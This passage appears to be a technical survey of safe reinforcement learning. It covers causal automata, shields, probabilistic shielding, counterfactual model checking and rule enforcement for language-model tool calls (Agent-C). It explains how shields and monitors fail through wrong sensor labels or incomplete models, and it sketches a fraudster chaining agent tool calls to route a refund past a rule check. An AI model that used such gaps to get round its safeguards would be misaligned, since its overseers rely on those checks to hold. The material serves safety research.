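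The patients' records show the same difference. Q-learning without the automaton takes the medicine at the second step in 95.0% of its test episodes. TCIRL takes any medicine in only 3.7% of its episodes and heads for the gene sites instead. TCIRL is also steadier than the network with four observations. Near the end of training, 39 of that network's 50 runs fell at least once from curing 90% or more of their test patients to 20% or fewer.

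The traffic result is less convincing evidence for causal knowledge because a fixed cycle of actions does almost as well. Corazza and colleagues searched for such cycles and found that repeating advance, hold, advance, hold, hold earns 63.2, only one point less than TCIRL. The double hold breaks the rhythm before the third pair is complete. A controller that remembers four observations can follow this cycle, so the network that earned 46.1 had enough memory to do much better but didn't learn how. Corazza and colleagues conclude that their comparison doesn't show that good traffic control requires tracking the cause. The best possible policy earns 68.3, so TCIRL isn't optimal either.

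### The automata they found

In gene therapy, all 50 runs ended with exactly the right automaton. Its five states track the visits to sites 1, 2, 1 and 4, and neither the decoy nor the medicine changes its state. The agents needed 2.2 revisions on average, and none revised its automaton after step 80,000.

The designers made the search easier by limiting the automaton's input to the four gene sites, the medicine cell and one label for all other cells, and by specifying in advance that those other cells never matter. The agent still had to discover the order of the visits, the repeated visit to site 1 and the irrelevance of site 3. These experiments don't show how well the search would work with dozens of irrelevant events.

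In traffic, every run ended with a seven-state automaton that gives the correct phase throughout every unfinished episode. These automata differ from the true one, and from each other, only on sequences with two advances in a row. The second advance ends the episode, so the agent never sees what would have happened next. But an automaton needs an arrow for every label in every state, so where there is no evidence, the solver can point the arrow to any state that keeps the automaton small.

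This is harmless for the agent, because the episode is over, but it can mislead a person who reads the automaton as a description of traffic. Suppose that in one run, the learned automaton has an arrow to the accepting state for a second advance in a row after two complete pairs. In the true automaton that arrow leads back to the start, because the double advance breaks the rhythm. An engineer who saw only the learned automaton would naturally conclude that two quick advances at that point cause congestion, and might keep the compulsory hold at another junction even though it doesn't prevent congestion there. If an unsupported arrow instead led from a dangerous pattern back to the start, the engineer might remove a rule that is needed.

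The problem also arises outside TCIRL. Xu, Gavran and colleagues note that several reward machines can be correct for the same environment and still differ on sequences that the environment doesn't permit. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) prove that an observer who sees an expert's behaviour but not the rewards can narrow down the expert's reward machine only to a class of machines that all lead to the same behaviour. One reason is that the environment may never trigger some of the machine's transitions.

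Corazza and colleagues could colour the deviating arrows red in their diagram because they knew the true automaton. An engineer working with a real road doesn't know it, but could grey out every arrow after which no marker has ever appeared. The engineer could also train several agents and compare their automata. An arrow that points somewhere different in each run can't be based on evidence, although one that always points to the same place might only reflect how the solver breaks ties.

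Even a fully correct automaton supports only a modest causal claim, because Corazza and colleagues use "causal" in their own narrow sense, not Pearl's. The traffic automaton doesn't represent navigation software, so it would presumably become false if the city banned that software. The model also covers only permanent changes, so it can't represent a traffic jam that clears overnight and returns when somebody repeats the pattern.

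### Harm comes before knowledge

The first hypothesis rejects everything, so every Phase 1 marker is consistent with it. Only a Phase 2 marker can contradict it, and those appear only after the switch. The agent must therefore trigger the cause before it can begin to learn what the cause is. This does no harm in gene therapy, where triggering the cause cures the patient, but in traffic the agent has to create congestion before it can learn how to avoid it.

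Causing congestion once is unlikely to be enough. If an agent chooses between hold and advance by tossing a coin, its episodes last six steps on average before two advances in a row end them, and about 7% of them contain the full harmful pattern. Each step in Phase 2 then has only about a 16% chance of showing two arrivals, so many of these episodes end without leaving any evidence. Such an agent would have caused congestion about 11 times by the first check for counterexamples, after 1,000 steps, and more than 300 times by step 29,000, when the last of the real agents had finished revising its automaton. The real agents acted almost as randomly, since more than 90% of their actions up to then were random by design.

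In the simulator, the "permanent" change lasts at most 100 steps, because the next episode starts in Phase 1 again. If the change were permanent, as it could be in a real city, what the agent learned from the first congestion would be accurate but of no further use.

The convergence proof relies on the agent producing every possible label sequence of the relevant length infinitely often, including the harmful one. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions therefore keeps causing congestion for as long as it trains, even after its automaton is correct.

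Even with a better search method, the agent would still need to make a first mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which until it tries one. Without prior knowledge or outside help, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

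Their remedy is a mentor whom the agent can ask what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, and the mentor's policy is of a kind that ordinary learning methods could learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

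A mentor would interfere with TCIRL's learning, though. Suppose a traffic engineer always tells the agent to hold when one more advance would complete the pattern. The road never enters Phase 2, so no Phase 2 marker appears and TCIRL never revises its first hypothesis. The agent would manage traffic safely, but its automaton would include no cause of congestion. The causal knowledge would have to come from the engineer, or from a simulator in which someone had already programmed it.

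### A correct model and a harmful policy

The traffic runs also show that finding the cause doesn't immediately change what the agent does. No run revised its automaton after step 29,000, so from then on every agent could track the phase correctly. Yet every run went through a period in which its policy entered the harmful phase in most test episodes, and the last such period ended at step 165,000. An agent could therefore have a correct model of what causes congestion and still cause it more often than not for up to 136,000 steps.

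All 50 runs of the baseline with the correct automaton also learned first to trigger the congestion and later to avoid it, and they too all avoided it from step 165,000 on. The delay therefore can't come from the search for the cause.

It arises because the automaton shows which actions lead to Phase 2, but not that Phase 2 is bad. The agent has to learn that from the rewards, one table entry at a time, and it rarely gets the chance, because it spends nearly all of its first 100,000 steps in Phase 1. The starting values probably make this worse. Every entry in the traffic table starts at 60, which is high for a congested road, so the agent can overrate states it has hardly visited and seek them out.

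Someone who inspected an agent at step 50,000 could have confirmed that its automaton was right and wrongly concluded that the agent would avoid the pattern. To predict the agent's behaviour, they would also have had to look at the table or watch the agent play.

The TCIRL agent still entered the harmful phase in 2.8% of the final test episodes (about 70 out of 2,500), about as often as the baseline with the correct automaton. TCIRL uses the automaton only as memory. The same automaton can be used to detect exactly when one more advance would complete the pattern, so a shield could have blocked that single action from step 29,000 on, without waiting for the agent to learn that congestion is bad.

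## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent learns

A shield checks each of an agent's actions before it reaches the environment and blocks those that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard construction for reinforcement learning. The shield has to work from the agent's first step, so it can't depend on what the agent has learned. It needs a safety formula and a model of how the environment may respond.

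### A tank that must not overflow

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to keep the heating bill low. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second regardless of the valve. The safety formula is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) ∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

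The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

Looking one second ahead isn't enough to enforce this formula. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres, nothing overflows in the next second. But after two seconds the level may be 99. Closing the valve then breaks the three-second rule, and leaving it open may flood the room.

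The construction therefore plans ahead by solving a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent, who chooses the environment's response at every step:

1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton that enters an error state when a run breaks a rule.
2. Write the model of the environment as a second automaton, which reads actions and observations and accepts every run that the real tank can produce.
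3. Pair the states of the two automata to get the positions of the game. The tank has 602 of them.
4. Remove every position in which a rule is already broken. Then remove every position from which the opponent can force the game into a removed one, and repeat until nothing changes. The remaining positions are the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever.
5. In each position, allow only those actions that keep the game in the winning region whatever the opponent does.

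For the tank, step 4 works backwards from 100 litres. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is a losing position, because 2 more litres may flow in. The limit drops to 96 litres for two more seconds and 94 for three. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It allows closing the valve only at 4 litres or more, because three seconds of outflow can remove 3 litres.

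The shield guards against everything the model allows, even rare cases such as water arriving at the full rate for three seconds while nobody draws any. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation could follow no matter what the agent did next.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The learning algorithm can then penalize the unsafe choice or give it the reward the replacement earned. Either way, the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

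### The model is causal knowledge with actions added

The model of the tank describes what causes what, and when. For example, opening the valve raises the level by 0 to 2 litres within a second. Alshiekh and colleagues call such a model an abstraction and require its automaton to accept every run that the environment can produce. Corazza and colleagues (2024) require the same of a causal diagram. Both use the automaton to exclude runs that cannot happen.

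The shield's automaton reads both the agent's actions and the events, but the causal automaton for the coffee-and-soda office reads only events, so it has no information about which movement knocks over the flower pot. To build a shield for this office, a designer would have to add the floor plan.

Another difference is that promises without a deadline don't help a shield, because the opponent can put off keeping them forever.

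With the floor plan added, a shield for the rule G ¬pot would block the step into the flower pot. It would still let the agent take the soda, because an agent that stands still behind the one-way door never touches the pot. Early stopping saves the agent's time behind the door but does not block any action. To keep Yi Ren's robot out of room B, the designer would need another safety rule, such as never entering a room with no way out.

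### One blocked action at the traffic lights

In the 2026 traffic task of Corazza and colleagues, the agent causes lasting congestion by playing the pair "hold, advance" three times in a row. They did not test a shield, so the following is this report's own derivation from their automaton. The automaton tracks how much of the pattern the latest actions have completed. H stands for hold and A for advance.

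| Pattern so far | After a hold | After an advance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H | Nothing |
| H | H | HA |
| HA | HAH | Nothing |
| HAH | H | HAHA |
| HAHA | HAHAH | Nothing |
| HAHAH | H | Congestion |

The safety rule forbids reaching "congestion", so this is the only state to remove at first. Holding in any of the other six states leads to a state other than congestion, so the opponent can't force the agent into congestion and all six belong to the winning region. The shield therefore blocks only one action in one state, the advance after HAHAH, and always allows holding.

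The shield can't conflict with the task's rule against two advances in a row, because it only ever replaces an advance with a hold.

The shield would reduce reward only slightly. Without it, a controller that starts with a hold, holds after every advance and tries to advance after every hold causes congestion at step six. The shield changes the sixth action to a hold, and from then on the controller repeats the cycle hold, advance, hold, advance, hold. Corazza and colleagues calculated that this cycle earns an average of 63.6 points per episode, compared with 64.2 for TCIRL.

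All this requires the true automaton. Suppose the shield used the wrong hypothesis from the earlier example, that any three advances cause congestion. It would block the third advance of every episode, and the red light would then stay at one junction until the episode ended. The mistake would also be permanent, because only an episode with three advances could disprove the hypothesis, and the shield would prevent every such episode.

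### Violations during training

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields in several simulations.

| Task | Safety rule | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 and a 15 × 9 grid | No crashes, and on the smaller grid no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Penalties for violations | No penalties |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | Still crashing at the end of training | No crashes |
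| Submarine in the video game *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without any rescued divers | Not reported | No violations |

These results are described in words and reward curves, without violation counts, so how many crashes the shield prevented is unknown. The shielded car also learned faster, while the submarine's score stayed about the same. In the water tank, shielded agents found the best policy significantly sooner.

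Shields don't always speed up learning. In the grid and car tasks, violations reduced the agent's reward, so the shield helped by preventing mistakes the agent would otherwise have had to unlearn. *Planning for Potential*, by den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, studies tasks in which obeying the rules makes rewards harder to reach. In one, a chatbot recommends bank products to simulated customers, following rules from a real regulatory document. It gains 20 points if it meets the customer's needs but loses one for every turn of the conversation, so any question the rules force it to ask lowers its score.

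Each agent trained on 30,000 dialogues, with a test of 500 dialogues after every 1,000. All the agents without a shield broke the rules. The agent with an ordinary shield failed to learn the task, with an average accuracy of 0.00.

den Hengst and colleagues solved this by using the safety game a second time. For every game position g, their algorithm computes the distance Δ(g), which is the smallest number of moves to a goal that never leaves the winning region. It then gives each position a potential Φ and adds the change in potential to the reward:

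Φ(g) = c × [Δ(start) − Δ(g)]

new reward = r + γΦ(g′) − Φ(g)

Here c sets the size of the bonus, and g′ is the next position. In a smaller example, a car has to leave a gated car park, and the rule is that it must not drive until the gate is open. The goal is three moves away at the start and two once the gate is open. Opening the gate therefore raises the potential from 0 to c and earns a bonus of γc.

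The agent can't collect this bonus repeatedly. If the gate closes again, the agent loses c one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to γc, which exactly cancels the bonus. Because the extra rewards cancel in this way on every detour, they don't change which policy is best.

The chatbot with both the shield and the bonus was about as accurate as the unshielded agents. This result is better evidence for a combined gain in speed and safety than Partovi Aria and Xu's reward curves, because den Hengst and colleagues recorded accuracy and violations separately. But their chatbot figures come from test dialogues. The unshielded agents probably broke more rules during training, when they chose between 5% and 30% of their actions at random.

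### When some risk is unavoidable

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks every action that has any chance of leading to harm. In the four-door task, one attempt in ten at door B ends in the trap at door D. If a rule forbade entering door D early, the shield would therefore block every attempt to open door B, and the agent could never finish.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) argues that complete safety is often impossible to achieve. A common type of probabilistic shield checks each action separately and blocks only those that raise the risk too much. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this type doesn't guarantee any overall level of safety, because small risks add up. If a shield allows a 1% risk at each of 20 steps, the risk over the whole run can reach 18%.

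They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk below a limit and still allow every safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends a delivery robot to one of two buildings each day. Each building has a shortcut on which the robot always breaks a vase, and the owner accepts a 50% chance of a broken vase per day. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one building is acceptable, whichever building it is, but a robot that takes both shortcuts breaks a vase every day.

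The shield observes only the building the robot has reached and has no information about what the robot would have done in the other one. To stay within the limit, it has to restrict at least one of the shortcuts, which interferes with a robot that was acceptable. Heck and colleagues propose building shields from recorded histories. These shields stay within the limit and allow more actions as the records grow, but they can need a great many records.

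Such shields still require the probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from data and allow for error. Suppose a robot slipped on 3 of 100 recorded crossings of a wet floor, and the owner accepts a 5% risk of slipping. The estimated risk is 3%, but with so few crossings, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the true risk could be above the owner's limit.

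In their method, the opponent in the safety game picks the worst probabilities within such a range, here 8.5%. If the robot also has a risk-free detour, the shield lets it cross up to 59% of the time, because 0.59 × 8.5% is about 5%, the limit. If the true risk is 6%, a shield that relied on the 3% estimate would break the limit, but this one keeps the risk at about 3.5%. Over longer runs, the shield tracks how much of the permitted risk is left.

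Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found in experiments that shields built on simple estimates can violate the safety limit. Their own shields stayed within it, and agents using them earned more reward as the number of samples grew. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence, but not with certainty.

Designers who don't trust any probabilities can assume the worst case instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TempestPy, a tool that can replace chance events with free choices by the opponent. This makes the shield more cautious again, so it would block door B.

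A learned model needs data from earlier runs or from a simulator. If the earlier runs used a real machine without a shield, they already carried the risks that the shield is meant to prevent. TCIRL has the same problem with congestion.

### How the guarantee can fail

A shield's guarantee holds only if its labels are correct. If the tank's sensor shows 90 litres when the real level is 95, the shield allows the agent to open the valve. Up to 6 litres can then flow in over the next three seconds, which could overflow the tank. In the *Seaquest* experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A shield on a real submarine would depend on a depth gauge and an oxygen meter, which can be wrong.

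The model also has to include every way the environment can respond. Suppose the water pressure rises and 3 litres flow in per second, although the model allows only 2. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits, and a second later the level is 96, when the model allows at most 95. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. From then on, the shield blocks nothing. If the valve stays open for two more seconds, the level can reach 102 litres.

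The observation at 96 litres could have served as a warning. Den Hengst and colleagues suggest using such contradictions to correct the model or to hand control to a human operator or a backup policy.

Finally, shielding works only if the agent always has a safe action. Suppose the city in the traffic task adds a rule against holding twice in a row, so that nobody waits too long at a red light. The rules also forbid two advances in a row, so the agent has to alternate, and alternating completes the harmful pattern by step seven at the latest. Every position of the game, including the first, is therefore lost, so no shield exists, and the designer finds this out before training starts.

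An agent can also have no safe action even when its shield is correct, because the shield's guarantee covers only runs that start in the winning region. For example, if a technician opens the tank's valve by hand at 97 litres and then switches on the shield, closing the valve breaks the three-second rule and leaving it open may cause a flood.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Language models increasingly act as agents by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the sequence of these calls. In one example, a shop's agent may open an order only after confirming the customer's identity, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

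Agent-C keeps a trace of all earlier calls and their results. While the model is writing a new call, a solver checks whether adding it to the trace would break a rule. If so, Agent-C has the model generate a different call.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The tests measured compliance by models that were already trained, so they give no evidence about harm during learning.

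| Model | Rule compliance without Agent-C | Rule compliance with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules without Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Without safeguards, models with downloadable weights complied with the formal rules 37.8% of the time on average. An earlier rule-based system, AgentSpec, raised this to 82.3%, and Agent-C raised it to 100%. A mistake in translating the shop's policy into those rules would not lower these figures.

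Tool calls are fairly easy to label correctly because each has a name and definite arguments, but free text is harder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which treats a whole conversation as a trace and checks it against rules about the past. TemporalGuard first has to turn messages into events, and whether a customer has "agreed" to something can be a matter of interpretation.

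Rules about the past also work in reinforcement learning. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, blocks actions using formulas that refer only to what has already happened. The traffic shield can be written this way, as "never advance if the last five actions were hold, advance, hold, advance, hold". Checking this rule while the agent is running doesn't require a game or a model, because someone has already worked out when advancing is dangerous. "Never open the valve above 93 litres" is just as easy to check, but the number 93 comes from solving the game.

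None of these systems for language models appears to use causal knowledge in the way a shield does. Agent-C checks the trace, the proposed call and the current records, but it doesn't predict what the call will cause. *SoK* mentions "causal past logics" for groups of cooperating agents. In distributed computing, an event's causal past usually means the earlier events that could have influenced it through messages. This gives information about order but doesn't show which action leads to harm. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites ProbGuard, which monitors agents using probabilistic prediction. This is closer to looking ahead, although a prediction can be good without being based on causes.

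Causal knowledge could help enforce a refund rule in Kamath and colleagues' shop. Refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card, and Agent-C checks this when the agent calls the returns tool. Suppose the shop's software also automatically refunds the card on file whenever someone cancels an order. A fraudster could ask the agent to change the card on file and then cancel the order. If the only rule about refunds applies to the returns tool, both calls pass the check and the money goes to the wrong card. A shield would block the cancellation if its model included the automatic refund.

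## Checking what a trained agent will do

Once training ends and the policy is fixed, a designer can use model checking to calculate, without running the agent, how often it will break a rule. This requires the policy, a probabilistic model of the environment, and an automaton for the rule. Unlike a shield, model checking does not change the agent's actions.

### From a policy to a probability

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from a hall to a ward and must disinfect itself before it goes in. The rule is ¬ward W clean, and its automaton has the states "dirty", "clean" and "broken". The environment has three states:

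- In the hall, the robot can enter the ward, which always works, or head for the disinfection station. On the way to the station, it misses the turn one time in ten and rolls into the ward.
- At the station, it runs the sprayer and returns to the hall. The sprayer works 80% of the time.
- In the ward, the run ends.

A careful policy heads for the station whenever the automaton is in "dirty" and enters the ward whenever it is in "clean". Because the policy determines every action, only chance affects what happens next. The result is a Markov chain, a set of situations with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next.

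| Location and automaton state | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Hall, dirty | 90%: station, dirty. 10%: ward, broken |
| Station, dirty | 80%: hall, clean. 20%: hall, dirty |
| Hall, clean | 100%: ward, clean |

Let h be the probability of an eventual violation from "hall, dirty", and s the same probability from "station, dirty". The table gives two equations:

h = 0.1 + 0.9 s

s = 0.2 h

Substituting the second equation into the first gives h = 0.1 / 0.82, or about 12.2%. A policy that visits the station once and then enters the ward, whether or not the sprayer worked, breaks the rule with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%.

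The calculation is most useful for rare violations. If a policy breaks a rule once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding no violations, while the equations give the exact figure. But any mistake in the model carries over into the calculation. If the robot actually misses the turn one time in five, the careful policy breaks the rule 23.8% of the time, nearly twice as often as calculated.

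### Another policy, or another past

Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025), in *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes*, extend this kind of checking to questions about changes of policy. Their language is called Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic (PCFTL), and its central operator is

I@t.P≥p(φ)

I is a change of policy that begins t steps before the end of an observed run. The statement is true if φ would hold with probability at least p after that change. A related operator subtracts the probability of φ under one policy from its probability under another.

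When t is 0, the question is an interventional one about how likely φ is if the agent switches policy now. Switching the hospital robot from the hasty policy to the careful one at the start of a run raises the probability of keeping the rule from 72% to 87.8%. The operator is mainly a convenience here, since anyone with the model could build the Markov chain for each policy and compare them.

When t is greater than 0, the question is counterfactual, and the chance events stay the same as in the observed run. For example, if the hasty policy controlled the agent in that run, we can ask what the careful policy would have done in its place from the beginning.

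| What happened under the hasty policy | Share of runs | Was the rule broken? | Chance that the careful policy would have broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot missed the turn | 10% | Yes | 100% |
| The sprayer worked | 72% | No | 0% |
| The sprayer failed | 18% | Yes | 12.2% |

Both policies begin by heading for the station, so a robot that missed the turn under one would have missed it under the other. After a failed spray, the careful robot would have gone back for another try, with the usual 12.2% risk. The average of the three answers, weighted by their shares, is 12.2%, which is the interventional answer. A hospital investigating one violation would learn more from the separate rows. If the robot missed the turn, for example, changing the policy would not have helped, and the hospital should check the steering.

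PCFTL can also follow the altered run past the end of the recording. This matters when two policies both avoid an obstacle during the recorded steps but one ends up heading towards it.

### The same probabilities with opposite answers

The hospital example was easy because the two policies take the same actions until the sprayer fails. When policies take different actions under the same chance events, the answer depends on how those events affect outcomes in the environment, which transition probabilities don't specify.

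Kazemi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model. At each step, it draws one random number for every possible next state, adds the logarithm of that state's probability, and moves to the state with the highest total. To answer a counterfactual question, the algorithm draws many sets of random numbers, keeps those that reproduce the observed run, and replays them with the new policy.

Their example is an unreliable light. Pressing the switch changes the light 90% of the time, and doing nothing leaves it as it was 90% of the time. In the observed run, the light was on, the agent did nothing, and the light went off. The usual probability that the light would have gone off if the agent had pressed the switch is 90%, but Gumbel-max gives 100%. For "off" to be chosen when it had only a 10% chance, its random number must have been larger than the one for "on" by more than log 9, about 2.2. Pressing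 the switch raises the chance of "off" to 90%, so with the same random numbers, "off" would be chosen again.

Now suppose the light has a wiring fault that occurs on one step in ten and reverses the effect of the agent's action. Each action still has the same outcome probabilities as before. But if the light went off when nobody touched it, the fault must have occurred, and the same fault would have kept the light on if the agent had pressed the switch. The answer is now 0%. Experiments with the switch can't distinguish the two models, however many are run, because the models differ only in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

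Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that such counterfactuals have no unique answer. In a later paper, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the full range of answers that fit the transition probabilities. Let q be the probability of what actually happened, and p the usual probability of the outcome in question under the other action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

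max(0, (p + q − 1) / q) and min(1, p / q)

For the light, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so the range runs from 0 to 1 and the question has no useful answer. If the observed event had been common, with q at 0.9, the range would have been 0.89 to 1. Getting such a wide range for a rare event is a problem for anyone investigating accidents, which tend to be rare.

Assumptions can narrow the range. Under one of them, counterfactual stability, the observed outcome stays the same unless the new action raises the relative odds of a different one. This rules out the reversing fault and gives 100% for the light, but an electrician would have to say whether the assumption is true. With this assumption and a similar one, the ranges had an average width of 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a much less predictable one, where many answers therefore remained vague.

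Relying on Gumbel-max alone can lead to poor advice. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Lally and colleagues looked for policies that would have improved on recorded runs, then scored them under the least favourable causal model that fits the simulator. Policies chosen with the full ranges averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for those chosen with Gumbel-max.

These ranges assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from data. It handles outcomes measured by total reward and leaves more complex temporal-logic properties to future work, so a PCFTL answer about such a property still depends on the assumed causal model.

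### What the PCFTL experiments checked

Kazemi and colleagues tested PCFTL on simulated grids. In a 4 × 4 grid, the agent had to reach a goal within ten steps while avoiding an unsafe region, and each move had a one-in-ten chance of going astray. They recorded runs under a deliberately poor policy and asked how the best policy would have done in the same circumstances. The best policy would have done better, but the improvement would have been smaller if it had taken over one step later. Their histograms of these results are based on 1,000 repetitions with 100 runs each.

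The other tests used four 6 × 6 worlds from MiniGrid, a collection of small environments for reinforcement learning, with tasks such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal within 50 steps. Both policies were neural networks, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for only 200.

| Question | Answer in all four worlds | Simulated runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trained network finish the task at least 90% of the time? | Yes | 75 to 125 |
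| Would the barely trained network have done so in its place? | No | 25 to 50 |
| Would the barely trained network have done better? | No | 50 to 100 |

Kazemi and colleagues sampled runs instead of solving equations, stopping when the evidence was strong enough. Their test compares a true success rate of 88% with one of 92%. It starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 0.957 after each success and by 1.5 after each failure, and stops when the ratio falls to 0.21 (a pass) or rises to 16 (a fail). A policy that fails its first seven runs therefore fails the test, and one that succeeds in its first 36 passes. The trained networks needed at least 75 runs, so they probably failed a few of them.

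The settings allow up to a 20% chance of passing a policy that succeeds only 88% of the time, but only a 5% chance of failing one that succeeds 92% of the time. For a safety rule, a designer would want these two limits swapped.

The experiments show that the procedure runs quickly on neural networks. They provide little evidence about whether its counterfactual answers are right, because it is obvious without causal reasoning that 200 steps of training are worse than 10 million. All four MiniGrid formulas describe tasks to complete, and none contains a rule about harm.

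PCFTL's causal knowledge consists of the environment's transition probabilities, which give how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and the assumption about how chance works. It doesn't use the causal diagrams or mined formulas described earlier.

### Do agents trained on formulas obey them?

Checking matters partly because training on a temporal-logic formula does not reliably produce an agent that obeys it. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) provides some of the clearest figures on this. Its method, ACQL, turns the formula into an automaton and uses each automaton state to determine where the agent should go next and which condition it must not break. One neural network estimates future reward, and another predicts the smallest safety margin, measured by STL robustness, that will occur later in the run. The agent picks the action with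 the highest estimated reward among those with a predicted margin above zero.

Each combination of task and simulated robot had five agents, each trained for 5 million steps and tested in 16 runs of 1,000 steps. The comparison included two older methods, one based on reward machines and one that learns a separate skill for each goal.

| Task | ACQL, moving point | ACQL, quadcopter | ACQL, four-legged "ant" | Best older result on any robot |
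|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal 1, then goal 2 | 83.8% | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Reach both goals in any order | 98.8% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Reach a goal and never enter a forbidden region | 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Avoid the region until goal 1, then reach goal 2 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 2.5% |
| Visit both goals in turn and never enter the region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 0% |

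ACQL made a large difference in tasks with a region to avoid. The older methods either penalized violations or ended the run when one occurred, and neither approach worked well.

These are success rates, and a run can fail by entering the region or by never reaching the goal. Manganaris and colleagues don't separate the two, so the table gives only an upper limit on violations. The ant on the third task, for example, broke the rule in at most 15% of its runs.

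The averages also hide differences between agents. The 60% average for the moving point has a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is possible only if three of the five agents succeeded every time and the other two never did. A designer who relied on the average might deploy an agent that always fails, so each trained policy needs its own check.

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm in a cabinet, with three goals and two obstacles. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on a real arm. The simulation results are encouraging, but a policy that fails 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 16 runs.

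ACQL received no causal knowledge. The designer supplied the task and the safety rule, and the agent learned the effects of its actions by trial and error. The automaton accounts for only part of ACQL's success, because ACQL also relabels failed runs as if the place the agent reached had been its goal, which gives the agent more successes to learn from. Without this step, the average success rate over the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

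*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses formulas to produce a steadier reward. An ordinary automaton usually gives a reward only when the agent completes the task. The paper's quantitative reward monitor gives each formula a value between 0 and 1 at every step, so the agent gets partial credit. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run.

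They compared these monitors with true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 standard environments, using a separate score for how much of the task the agent completed. The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 environments, but the hand-written reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine. On an island where the agent must stay out of the water, the agent averaged 96.8% with the hand-written reward and 76.7% with the quantitative monitor.

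In a task where a cart has to reach a position while balancing a pole, the completion score is the average of progress and balance. A cart that keeps its pole upright and goes nowhere scores 50%, and so does one that reaches the goal with the pole fallen over. The score therefore can't be read as a violation rate. Scores are also averaged over episodes from throughout training, so they reflect both how fast an agent learned and how well it performed by the end. These agents had no causal knowledge, and any gain over the true-or-false monitors comes from the richer reward.

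### Goals without a deadline

No training method can be guaranteed to work for every formula. In 2021, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin studied a standard guarantee that, after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance, the agent's policy is very probably close to the best one. The calculation may use the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not the unknown transition probabilities. They proved that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas that can always be judged true or false after a fixed number of steps.

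Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved in the same year that no learning algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for safety specifications in general, even though a single bad event proves a violation.

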